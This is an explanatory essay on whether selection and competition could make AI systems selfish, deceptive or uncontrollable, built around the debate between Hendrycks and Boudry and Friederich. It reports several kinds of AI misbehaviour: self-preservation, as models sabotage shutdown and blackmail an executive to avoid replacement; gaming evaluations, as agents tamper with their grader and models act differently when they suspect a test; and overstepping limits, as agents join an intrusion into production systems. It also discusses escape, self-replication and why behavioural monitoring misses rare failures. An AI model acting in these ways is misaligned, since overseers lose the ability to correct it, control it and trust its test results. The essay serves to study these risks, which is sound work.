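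Some evidence suggests that AI systems will try to get around their evaluators. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI involving about 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents were not competing to leave copies, so this wasn't natural selection, but it suggests that display and escape may not require many resources.

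### After control ends

If control works and then stops, selection again favours whatever reproduces best without control. Suppose alignment reduces normal growth by 5%, shocks are rare, and people treat all machines alike. If there are initially 99 fully aligned instances for every self-directed one, and 50 AI generations pass in each human generation, the aligned share falls to 88% after one human generation, 37% after two and 4% after three.

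Alignment erodes more slowly if people keep favouring aligned machines. In three simulated cases where they did, the average aligned share was heading for between 20% and 48%, but it typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or several centuries, to get close. The share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation, so someone checking after 20 years would have seen little sign of trouble.

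People would also have centuries to respond. Retraining may be the greater danger, because a developer can alter the behaviour of an entire lineage in one training run, without any selection among instances. A company that retrained its models for profit alone could undo their alignment in months.

### How far to trust the model

Most of Lo and Zhao's results assume that AI behaviour has already reached the level selection favours. Their simulations show that reaching it can take hundreds of AI generations, during which the costs, the shocks and the technology would all change. The results are better read as showing which way selection pushes AI behaviour than as forecasts.

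They also assume that instances in a lineage act independently, which lets a lineage mix the two kinds of behaviour. But copies of one model have the same weights and may well behave alike. If they all do the same thing in each generation, selection favours either full alignment or none. In the illustration with 0.5 of self-restoration for every instance, the best mixed lineage was 11% aligned. A lineage that had to act as one would do best with no alignment. Full alignment would be best only if self-restoration were worth less than about 0.22.

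Nobody knows the right numbers to put into the model. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they chose for illustration, with shock probabilities from 0.1% to 5% and alignment costs from 2% to 50%. In 2.4% of the combinations, selection favoured enough alignment for humans to survive. Because the ranges are guesses, this figure can't be read as the probability of human survival. It rose to 99.7% when they assumed more frequent shocks, more accurate targeting, lower alignment costs and a lower required share together. Adding a normal-time reward worth 20% of an instance's usual growth to the original assumptions raised the figure from 2.4% to 36.4%.

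The model's least realistic assumption is that people restore machines according to how well the machines have treated them. When an AI service fails today, the company that owns it restores it because customers are paying for it. Ordinary payment therefore seems more likely than disaster relief to keep machines helpful, and in the model it can work very well. But it works only if customers pay for what benefits them, and the ratings in Anthropic's study suggest that they sometimes prefer things that don't benefit them.

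### Machines as limbs

Butler soon tried a different answer. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), roughly "drunken night thoughts", he criticised "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, for treating machines as living creatures that would triumph over people. He now argued that machines are extra limbs, a view that a writer in *Erewhon* would later defend. In his account, an early ape picked up a stick, learned to walk upright with its help, and then found that the stick also served as a weapon and a lever. He counted every later invention as another limb, including the railway train, a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once.

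On this view machines are limbs, so it makes no sense to ask whether they will be kind, but it matters a great deal who owns them. Butler thought that rich and poor people now differed more in physical organisation than the supposed races of mankind did, because only a rich man could attach a steamship to himself. He called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. The joke has a serious side, because a machine can serve its owner perfectly and still be used against everyone else.

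Butler later moved away from this view. Taylor and Dorin write that by the time of *Erewhon*, he feared that machines were evolving as parasites on their makers.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal observed that people had spent thousands of years altering their surroundings but had hardly begun to alter themselves. He thought a mechanised human would be better suited to space, where needing plenty of oxygen and moist food is a handicap. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper summary of the book, described a human brain in a network of machinery and the eventual end of separate individuals. Bernal expected the result to be virtually a new species, or several, and gave this, or something like it, "about an even chance".

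### One evolutionary individual

Biologists have since given the idea of merger a more exact meaning. Several times in the history of life, separate organisms have combined into a unit that reproduces as a whole. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that growing interdependence could combine people and AI in the same way, so that selection would act on the pair. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible division of labour in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. In it, Hochberg says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening".

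Machines that depend on people will evolve to treat them well only if the two also pass to the next generation together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests a simple way this could happen. A law would require everyone to carry an AI device, and when a child was born, the contents of a parent's device would be copied to the child's. The software would then spread only if its owner had children, so software that helped people raise more children would become more common.

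Rainey supports the idea with an experiment on red and green bacteria living together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept the 30 communities closest to an even mixture and used each to start two new ones. The mixture lasted under this rule, even though the green cells grew faster. When the researchers instead chose the survivors at random, green had taken over after 35 rounds. Selecting whole communities overcame the green cells' advantage, but only because the researchers kept imposing the rule.

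Inherited devices would solve Lo and Zhao's targeting problem without inspectors, because each AI would benefit only from helping its own family. But the benefit would depend on how many children survived, not on how happy anyone was. A device that pushed its owner into having eight children would spread faster than one that helped its owner lead a contented life with two. At present, parents don't pass AI down this way. Companies supply the same model to millions of unrelated people and replace it within months, so its success hardly depends on how many children any one user has.

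*Instrumental succession* argues that a merger has already begun, because language models consist of patterns taken from human thought. But models and people could still fare differently, since a company can make another million copies of a model without anybody having a child. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a human–AI pair that evolved as one unit would need further organisation to count as one mind. A beehive also reproduces as a unit but still consists of separate bees. The person in such a pair might therefore still have separate interests, which the pair's success need not serve.

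Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) is more pessimistic about this than Hochberg's remark would suggest. Complex cells began when two simpler microbes joined. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

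Rainey suggests that businesses could also combine with AI into units that reproduce. Companies don't normally do this, but if AI held all of a company's routines, training methods and knowledge, the company's owners could copy the whole package to a new site and hire new people to work with it. Competition would favour the packages that replicated most reliably. The businesses would still need staff, and he expects them to choose, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

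## Whether selection will make AI systems selfish

Lo and Zhao calculate where selection would push AI systems, and Rainey describes how it might bind them to people or businesses. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether AI systems are already under such selection and whether it would favour selfish or obedient systems.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition weakens the safety measures companies and governments apply to AI, so natural selection may come to dominate its development. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

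He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. A male lion knows nothing about genes, for example, but if it kills another male's cubs, it can mate with their mother sooner. Such killings cause about a quarter of cub deaths. An AI that puts people out of work can be selfish in the same sense, even if it has no idea what a human is.

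Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so the systems will vary, and some will spread more widely than others. He replaces heredity with "retention", which requires only that new versions resemble earlier ones. A model trained from scratch meets this condition if its developers reuse old data or imitate a rival. Web browsers also evolve by this standard. In 2022, for example, Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in favour of a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

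Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law helps and nobody notices. Hendrycks expects customers to buy more of whatever gets results, and rivals to copy it. He thinks selection will also favour systems that merely look useful, or that are hard to switch off because a business relies on them.

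He sees a precedent in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that engineers could read. Later systems learn from data, which makes them much harder to understand. Developers accepted this because learning from data also made the systems far more capable.

### Why evolved kindness might not include people

Evolution has produced cooperation as well as selfishness, but Hendrycks doubts that its usual causes would make AI systems kind to people. One cause is kinship. Biologists summarise it in Hamilton's rule, by which a gene for helping relatives spreads if

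*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* the benefit to the one who gets help and *c* the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so a sacrifice that costs one offspring must give the sibling more than two. Between a person and an AI, *r* is practically zero, so no benefit is large enough. Between two copies of the same model it is close to 1, so kinship would lead AI systems to favour one another.

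Animals also help those who can return the favour, but people may have little to offer once AI systems are better at everything. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems would gain from including people only if the people improved its performance.

Very intelligent systems might instead work out that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if moral truths exist and reason can discover them, if those truths are good for humans, and if AI systems act on them. Someone who gave each of these three conditions a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all three together a 34% chance.

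These arguments are about evolution that nobody directs. People can also select for unselfish behavior. Labradors, for example, are gentle with children, who aren't their kin, because breeders chose gentle dogs.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which heritable traits affect reproduction, including dog breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that only blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors, tends to produce selfishness. Breeders, by contrast, can make dogs docile by killing the ones that bite.

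Hendrycks had anticipated this. He thinks people who choose AI systems under competitive pressure have little real choice, so their decisions amount to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that what the buyers want still matters.

The Price equation, a general description of evolution that Hendrycks cites in support of his argument, makes the disagreement more precise. If *z* is 1 for a selfish system and 0 for any other, the share of selfish systems changes in each generation by

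Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄,

where *w* is the number of descendants a system leaves, w̄ the average of *w*, and Δ*z* the difference between a system and its descendants. The covariance is positive if selfish systems leave more descendants than others, and negative if they leave fewer. Lewontin's conditions establish that some heritable traits affect fitness. They don't establish that selfishness is one of them, or in which direction it works.

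The other term includes retraining, which has no close equivalent in wild animals. Suppose 10% of models are deceptive and each leaves 1.2 times as many descendants as an honest model. Selection alone raises the deceptive share to 0.12/1.02, or 11.8%. But if developers retrain a fifth of the deceptive models' descendants to be honest, the share falls to 9.4%. In this example, retraining more than one in six of these descendants each generation is enough to reverse the effect of selection.

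Godfrey-Smith's scale of Darwinian processes, "Darwinian spaces", also has dimensions such as how faithfully offspring inherit traits, whether small changes have small effects, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension for AI, especially foresight in selection. An engineer who tries changes at random but keeps only obedient systems will still get obedient systems.

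They extend this to AI systems that escape human control, suggesting that a superintelligent system would plan its own evolution rather than submit to a blind process. That is plausible for a single system with no rivals. But if many such systems compete, those that plan to multiply will leave more descendants than those with other plans. Foresight within each lineage doesn't stop selection among lineages, which is why Bostrom thought that only a singleton could control evolution.

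### What customers reward

Hendrycks's argument relies on competition making AI less safe, but competition has made some technologies safer. Boudry and Friederich point to airlines, which lose passengers when their planes crash. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear reactors have become much safer under strict regulation, although critics of nuclear power predicted that competing operators would neglect safety.

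Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both. Engineers can list the main ways in which a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI can fail in far more ways, and nobody fully understands how it works. They reply that farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years without understanding inheritance. However, potato breeders have sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident.

The comparison with airlines is also weak because market competition favours safety only as far as customers can recognise it and want it. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a company may never learn that its AI agent cheated a supplier. Users may even enjoy being misled, as the ratings in Anthropic's study of conversations suggest.

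Part of this dispute is about what counts as "selfish". Suppose a flattering chatbot spreads because people like flattery. Hendrycks would call it selfish because it spreads against its users' interests. Boudry and Friederich would compare it to a cocker spaniel. One could say the spaniel's genes "manipulate" people with floppy ears, but they would reply that this adds nothing to the explanation that people like floppy ears. Both sides can expect more flattering chatbots, but they disagree about whether AI systems will come to seek power and resist being switched off.

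### Whether breeders can keep control

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry partly agree with Boudry and Friederich. They too distinguish breeding from selection in an open environment, and they don't claim that AI has already left human control. As Quillette notes, both groups also think the debate pays too much attention to the moment when AI matches human intelligence. But Müller and colleagues think the breeder's control over AI is much less secure than Boudry and Friederich do.

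People have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait makes an animal harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control cows and sheep. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises the worry that this selection will make AI systems more likely to deceive people and escape. This could happen even if every developer wanted obedient systems.

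Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He is right that ability doesn't create a motive to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may have a web browser, a company's passwords and permission to write code. If such an agent acquired a bad motive, greater ability would let it do much more harm.

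Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls the breeding of AI as a whole. Anyone can download an open model, alter it and publish the result. A company may select for docility, but a social network may prefer the version that keeps people scrolling, and a criminal may prefer the one that gets past filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding. Thousands of farmers created medieval crops this way, and dog owners with different tastes produced very different dogs. He compares an addictive AI to a cigarette, which harms people because a company wants to make money.

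Selection by many users isn't blind, but that is less reassuring than Boudry suggests. Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best without intending to change the breed. Users of open models often choose models in much the same way. If most of them separately prefer agents that don't stop to ask permission, the population of agents can shift that way without anyone intending it.

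New traits could also spread quickly. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues think a language model might predict which functions it needs to replicate, then find and add the code for them. Bacteria acquire resistance in a similar way, by taking genes from unrelated bacteria.

### Judging by outward behaviour

In their July 2026 letter, Müller and colleagues stress that breeders of complex AI systems can judge the systems only by their behavior. They call this "phenotypic" evaluation and say it can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that it has risks but adds that dog breeders had nothing better until modern genetics.

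A calculation supports Müller and colleagues here. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks, they can expect about 100 disastrous failures. Even if all 10,000 tests go well, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Dog breeders face the same problem on a smaller scale, because an undetected flaw in one puppy isn't copied to millions of others within hours, as it can be with a model.

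### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry had sent a short version of his criticism to PNAS, and Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they want governments to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

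Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, though COVID caused far more of them. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides are therefore closer on policy than their language suggests. They differ mainly about how soon the danger will arrive and how much control governments need before it does.

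They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deception gives a system dangerous leverage, whether it learned to deceive through evolution or training. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. A model trained on human writing continues the kind of story it is given, so it behaves like a rogue AI in a scenario about rogue AI and declares love in a romantic one. A moth's misleading wing pattern serves its genes, but he sees no comparable interest behind a model's false statements.

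He draws a similar distinction between two meanings of "goal": the lasting drives that evolved animals carry from one situation to the next, and the narrow target that somebody sets for a program. He thinks an AI will stay idle forever if nobody prompts it.

Boudry's account may be correct about where deceptive behaviour comes from, but the danger doesn't depend on its origin. If an agent that is merely playing a thief sends real money to the wrong account, the money is still lost. An agent playing an escaped AI could likewise make a working copy of itself. If the copies varied and some survived better than others, selection would give them the interest that Boudry says they lack.

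Rana and Singh try to turn the disagreement into something an inspector could check. A regulator would ask whether an AI system and the tools around it have five properties:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It can change them, for example by rewriting its code or merging with another model.
- Something decides which versions continue, such as a benchmark, sales or success in avoiding removal.
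- It can act on its surroundings through a browser, cloud servers or robots.

Rana and Singh also want developers to record each system's lineage, and to release an agent only if it can't rent computing power or deploy itself without supervision. They cite Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompts, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run. The list is useful, though many ordinary commercial agents would already have several of these properties. A regulator would still have to decide how much of each is too much, and Rana and Singh give few numbers for that.

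### Instrumental convergence

An AI system might also resist being switched off even if selection had played no part in its development. Most goals are easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has more resources and meets less interference, so a system with almost any goal may try to secure these things. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with the line "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro predicted that AI systems would have a strong drive towards self-preservation unless their makers designed them not to.

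Suppose an agent in training gets 100 points for finishing a job, and an operator interrupts 30% of jobs. An agent that accepts interruptions averages 70 points. One that prevents them loses 5 points for the effort and gets 95, so training will reinforce prevention if the agent ever tries it. The agent doesn't have to copy itself or value its own existence for this to happen. If the developer also gives 100 points for stopping when asked, accepting interruptions earns 100 and preventing them still earns 95.

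Hendrycks contrasts this with what he calls "fitness convergence", in which systems come to share whatever traits help them spread. The two can conflict. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. Hendrycks thinks such an obsessive system would do badly among competitors. Selection can also favour self-sacrifice. A worker bee that dies defending its hive helps its relatives pass on the genes they share, and a line of AI models could spread because each copy shuts down without resisting, if customers wanted that.

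### Two arguments that AI wants nothing

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects both routes to self-preservation. A living thing has to keep taking in energy and rebuilding its parts or it dies, and natural selection has given it drives to do so. An AI system has no such drive. If its electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to get the power back. People select AI for its usefulness, so Heylighen expects it to be servile. Heylighen worries more about chatbots that encourage users' delusions.

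Heylighen argues against instrumental convergence on the grounds that an AI trying to remove every possible obstacle to its goal could never finish listing the obstacles. If a chess player has 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, the game can unfold in 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, ways. No computer could examine them all, and the real world is far less orderly than chess. In his view, language models avoid this search because they have learned from human writing which next steps are plausible. He says those steps reflect human values, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using people as raw material.

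This argument would also rule out strong chess programs, which pursue a single goal and beat every human without examining 10^88 games. An agent doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice a message that it is about to be switched off. Human writing also has many examples of people lying to keep their jobs. Heylighen himself imagines an AI that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss, and he relies on further training to prevent this.

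Drexler makes a narrower argument in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. Every animal's ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies all its other abilities, whereas machine learning selects parameters and training methods for how well they perform a task. A model's weights remain in a file whether or not any copy is running. Boudry adds, quoting Drexler, that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up briefly for a single job, with no lasting individual to preserve.

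Drexler persuasively explains why today's models lack an animal's instinct for survival. His argument applies less to instrumental convergence. An agent halfway through a long job may act to protect the job, which could include keeping itself running.

### What the tests have found

The rival explanations predict different patterns of behaviour.

| Explanation | An AI should resist shutdown | Resistance should fall if |
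|---|---|---|
| Selection | after many generations in which resistant systems spread | people breed only from systems that accept shutdown |
| Instrumental convergence | when shutdown would keep it from a goal | shutdown no longer conflicts with the goal |
| Story continuation | when its situation resembles fiction about rogue AI | the situation looks ordinary |

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere, and the highest sabotage rate was 97%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then ran a version in which they told models plainly that shutdown took priority over the problems, and the models they tested complied.

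Selection is a poor explanation for this resistance to shutdown, because no earlier generation of these models had spread by avoiding shutdown. The DeepMind result suggests that the models were acting to finish the task, and that the instructions didn't make clear which one took priority. Resisting shutdown in order to finish a task is a mild form of instrumental convergence. Palisade also found that resistance depended on how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation, as Boudry's account would predict.

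The same year, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The scenario left few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

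In a further version, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts somewhat against Boudry's view, because if the model were only playing a part in a story, one might expect more blackmail when it recognised the story as invented. But Anthropic didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

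Boudry expects such behaviour to become rarer, because laboratories respond to it by retraining their models. He cites the writer Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, with newer models scoring better on alignment tests. Boudry sees this as domestication working as intended.

Better scores are hard to interpret if models can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs. If it suspects a test in 95% of the runs and misbehaves only in the others, it misbehaves in 60% of the runs where it suspects nothing. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the rate is 3% whether or not it suspects a test. A developer who looks only at the overall score can't distinguish these two cases. This is a serious weakness of what Müller and colleagues call phenotypic evaluation.

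So far, the evidence fits training and instrumental convergence better than it fits Darwinian selection. Models have sometimes resisted shutdown or used blackmail to avoid replacement, but no test has shown that they did so because this behaviour had helped their predecessors leave more copies.

### What would change their minds

Boudry says that for deception to count as Darwinian, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be heritable and raise fitness in the environment where selection takes place. Researchers could look for this among the published descendants of open models by measuring how often each model misleads its users, then checking whether the more deceptive models have more descendants and pass the trait on. A positive covariance between deceptiveness and number of descendants over several generations would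 support Hendrycks, and a negative one would support Boudry and Friederich. An AI lineage that kept spreading on computers whose owners were trying to remove it would be stronger evidence for Hendrycks, because it would no longer be under domestication.

Hendrycks says that anyone who dismisses natural selection must show either that it won't occur or that it will be weak. To show that it will be weak, they would have to establish that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones and that they will face little competition, which would be hard in 2026. But he omits the possibility that selection is strong and favours obedience. He would have reason to reconsider if companies regularly lost customers after their models misbehaved, and if misbehaviour in real use kept falling while competition grew fiercer.

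The precautionary argument made by Müller and colleagues is harder to refute, because it doesn't weaken much when nothing bad happens. Their claim that selection for ability erodes control is easier to test. It would look doubtful if several generations of more capable models were easier to stop and correct, including in situations that didn't look like tests. A reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings would also answer their objection to judging models by outward behaviour.

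Heylighen and Drexler would have to reconsider if an agent with no unfinished task, and no prompt that resembled fiction, tried to keep itself running or gathered resources nobody had asked for. If capable agents with long-term goals readily accepted interruption without being trained to, believers in instrumental convergence would have to reconsider too. This second test is difficult to run on commercial models because their developers usually train them to follow instructions before anyone else can test them.

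## What the stories can show, and their effect on AI trained on them

Nobody has yet seen an AI lineage evolve out of human control, so people who argue about the possibility often use stories. A story can show that a chain of causes is conceivable, and it can expose an unnoticed assumption. In Dneprov's story, Cookling assumes that the crab that survives will also be the best weapon, but it isn't. The point holds even though Dneprov invented the island, much as a mathematician can refute a general claim with a made-up counterexample. But the story doesn't help us estimate how often real breeding programmes would go wrong like this, because Dneprov chose the outcome.

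### The objection from fictional evidence

People who hear about advanced AI often ask whether it will be like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He argued that people treat the films like history from another planet that might repeat itself here, even though few think they are prophecies. He had caught himself making a similar mistake. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much smarter, Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he too was treating fiction as evidence.

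A forecaster can list several outcomes and give each a probability, but a novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky parodied fiction written like a forecast, with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. If a plot needs ten independent developments, each with a 70% chance, the chance of all ten happening is about 2.8%. If it needs twenty, the chance is about 0.08%.

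Starting from a film also skips most of the work of forecasting. Yudkowsky treats the world of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, which means its odds are about one to 2^100 before any evidence. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so it takes 98 bits to raise them to one to four and only five more to reach eight to one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to show that the hypothesis deserves attention, and someone who starts by asking "Will AI be like *The Matrix*?" has none of that evidence.

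A film also works better with an enemy the audience can see and understand, and with a struggle slow enough for people to fight back. Bostrom, whom Yudkowsky quotes, asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That would be dull to watch, though it may be much more probable than a war in which heroes drive off the robots.

Writers about evolving machines have accommodated these needs to different degrees. Čapek's robots despise their masters and storm a building. Dick's automatic factories don't hate anyone, and Lem's clouds of tiny machines only react. Gradual displacement is the hardest mechanism to dramatise, because nothing decisive happens on any one day. Forster gets his climax by making the Machine break down, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* the harm comes from machines that keep working.

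The early stories also lean towards disaster. In most of those Taylor and Dorin describe, people die out or degenerate. In Joseph Kelleam's *Rust* (1939), robots that have outlived humanity try and fail to build more of their kind before they corrode. A. E. van Vogt's *M 33 in Andromeda* (1943) is an exception, because its human explorers defeat a galaxy-sized intelligence by building a self-reproducing machine that makes torpedoes. Pulp magazines had to sell copies, and catastrophe sells, so the number of unhappy endings is weak evidence of how likely such outcomes are. Taylor and Dorin also searched mainly in English.

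### Stories that raise a question

The usual reply is that nobody can estimate the probability of something they have never thought of. In June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. Reagan got the question from the film and the evidence from the general's staff, which seems about the best use anyone can make of a story.

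The effect of stories on public opinion is harder to show. In a British survey published in 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked people about eight common narratives of AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, AI that makes life easier and AI that extends life, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. But the survey did not test whether stories caused these feelings, and people who already distrust machines may prefer frightening films.

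Researchers also use vivid scenarios. Anthropic's blackmail test, which involves an executive's secret affair, resembles the plot of a thriller. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team as saying the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. Unlike a film, the test produced real data, because nobody scripted the models' behavior. But researchers invented the situation and chose it partly for its effect, so Yudkowsky's warning applies to anyone who remembers the blackmail and forgets how few other options the model had.

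### How a story might shape a model

Language models may generalise from fictional evidence in a more literal way. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, including what artificial characters do next in novels and film summaries. Developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. In situations this later training doesn't cover, the model may behave as its pretraining text would lead one to expect of an AI. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment" when the behaviour is harmful. The idea is close to Boudry's view that models continue the kind of story they are given, but it adds the testable claim that pretraining on different text would produce a different model.

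Besides fiction, the web pages used to train AI include technical papers about deceptive AI and newspaper articles about rogue chatbots. If the hypothesis is right, warnings about dangerous AI also help make AI more dangerous.

### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For one model, they used a list of banned terms to remove the roughly 9% of pretraining documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly.

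They then gave each model 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered a good action and a bad one, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model itself. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before and after they all received the same further training as assistants. In the tests after that training, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

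| Text about AI in training | Before assistant training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |

The good examples made by far the clearest difference. They also lowered the rate before assistant training from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions from a textbook for which the researchers had written no documents. However, they reduced average scores on standard tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

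The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. Rates of 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the bad examples added throughout made no difference on the textbook questions. After assistant training, the model that had read them from the start behaved better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away later. They trained only one model on each mixture, because a single run takes about 20,000 hours of processor time, so some of the odder results may be due to chance.

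The filter removed fiction along with all other text about AI, so the main experiment can't separate the effect of novels from that of news. In a smaller experiment, the researchers wrote a kindly AI into public-domain books, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast artificial companion. They also tried 28,872 new stories about a virtuous invented entity. Both sets worked much less well than the targeted documents. Much of a story describes scenery and other characters, and Huck's companion faces situations very unlike deciding whether to deceive its developers. If this is why friendly stories have so little effect, most stories about killer robots should have little effect too.

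### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini and reported the results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, a stage called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and the later stages. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code through reinforcement learning, with no safety training that might hide the effect.

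On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In conversations, the order mostly disappeared. Both midtrained models did as well as the third or better, and the model trained on text about bad AI did best on one test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores were about the same.

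One possible reason is that training on documents about either kind of misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent, so a model learns more quickly from later training what to avoid. Another is that the documents taught the models to recognise when they were being tested, which would explain why both sets appeared to help. OpenAI did not control for this second possibility.

### Teaching Claude Why

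Anthropic got better results from fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. It considers three possible causes: the safety training rewarded bad behaviour by mistake, the training for ability had bad side effects, or the safety training left a gap that the model filled from its pretraining. It settles on the third. Nearly all the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of a model using tools such as email.

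In an experiment that supports this, researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the AI's name in the prompt. It misbehaved fairly often as Claude, but considerably more often under other names. The difference suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that another name brought back more of what the model had learned about AI in general.

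The team then had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. None was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories before ordinary chat training significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. A later set of about 12,000 stories described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, and showed it setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The best mixture of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

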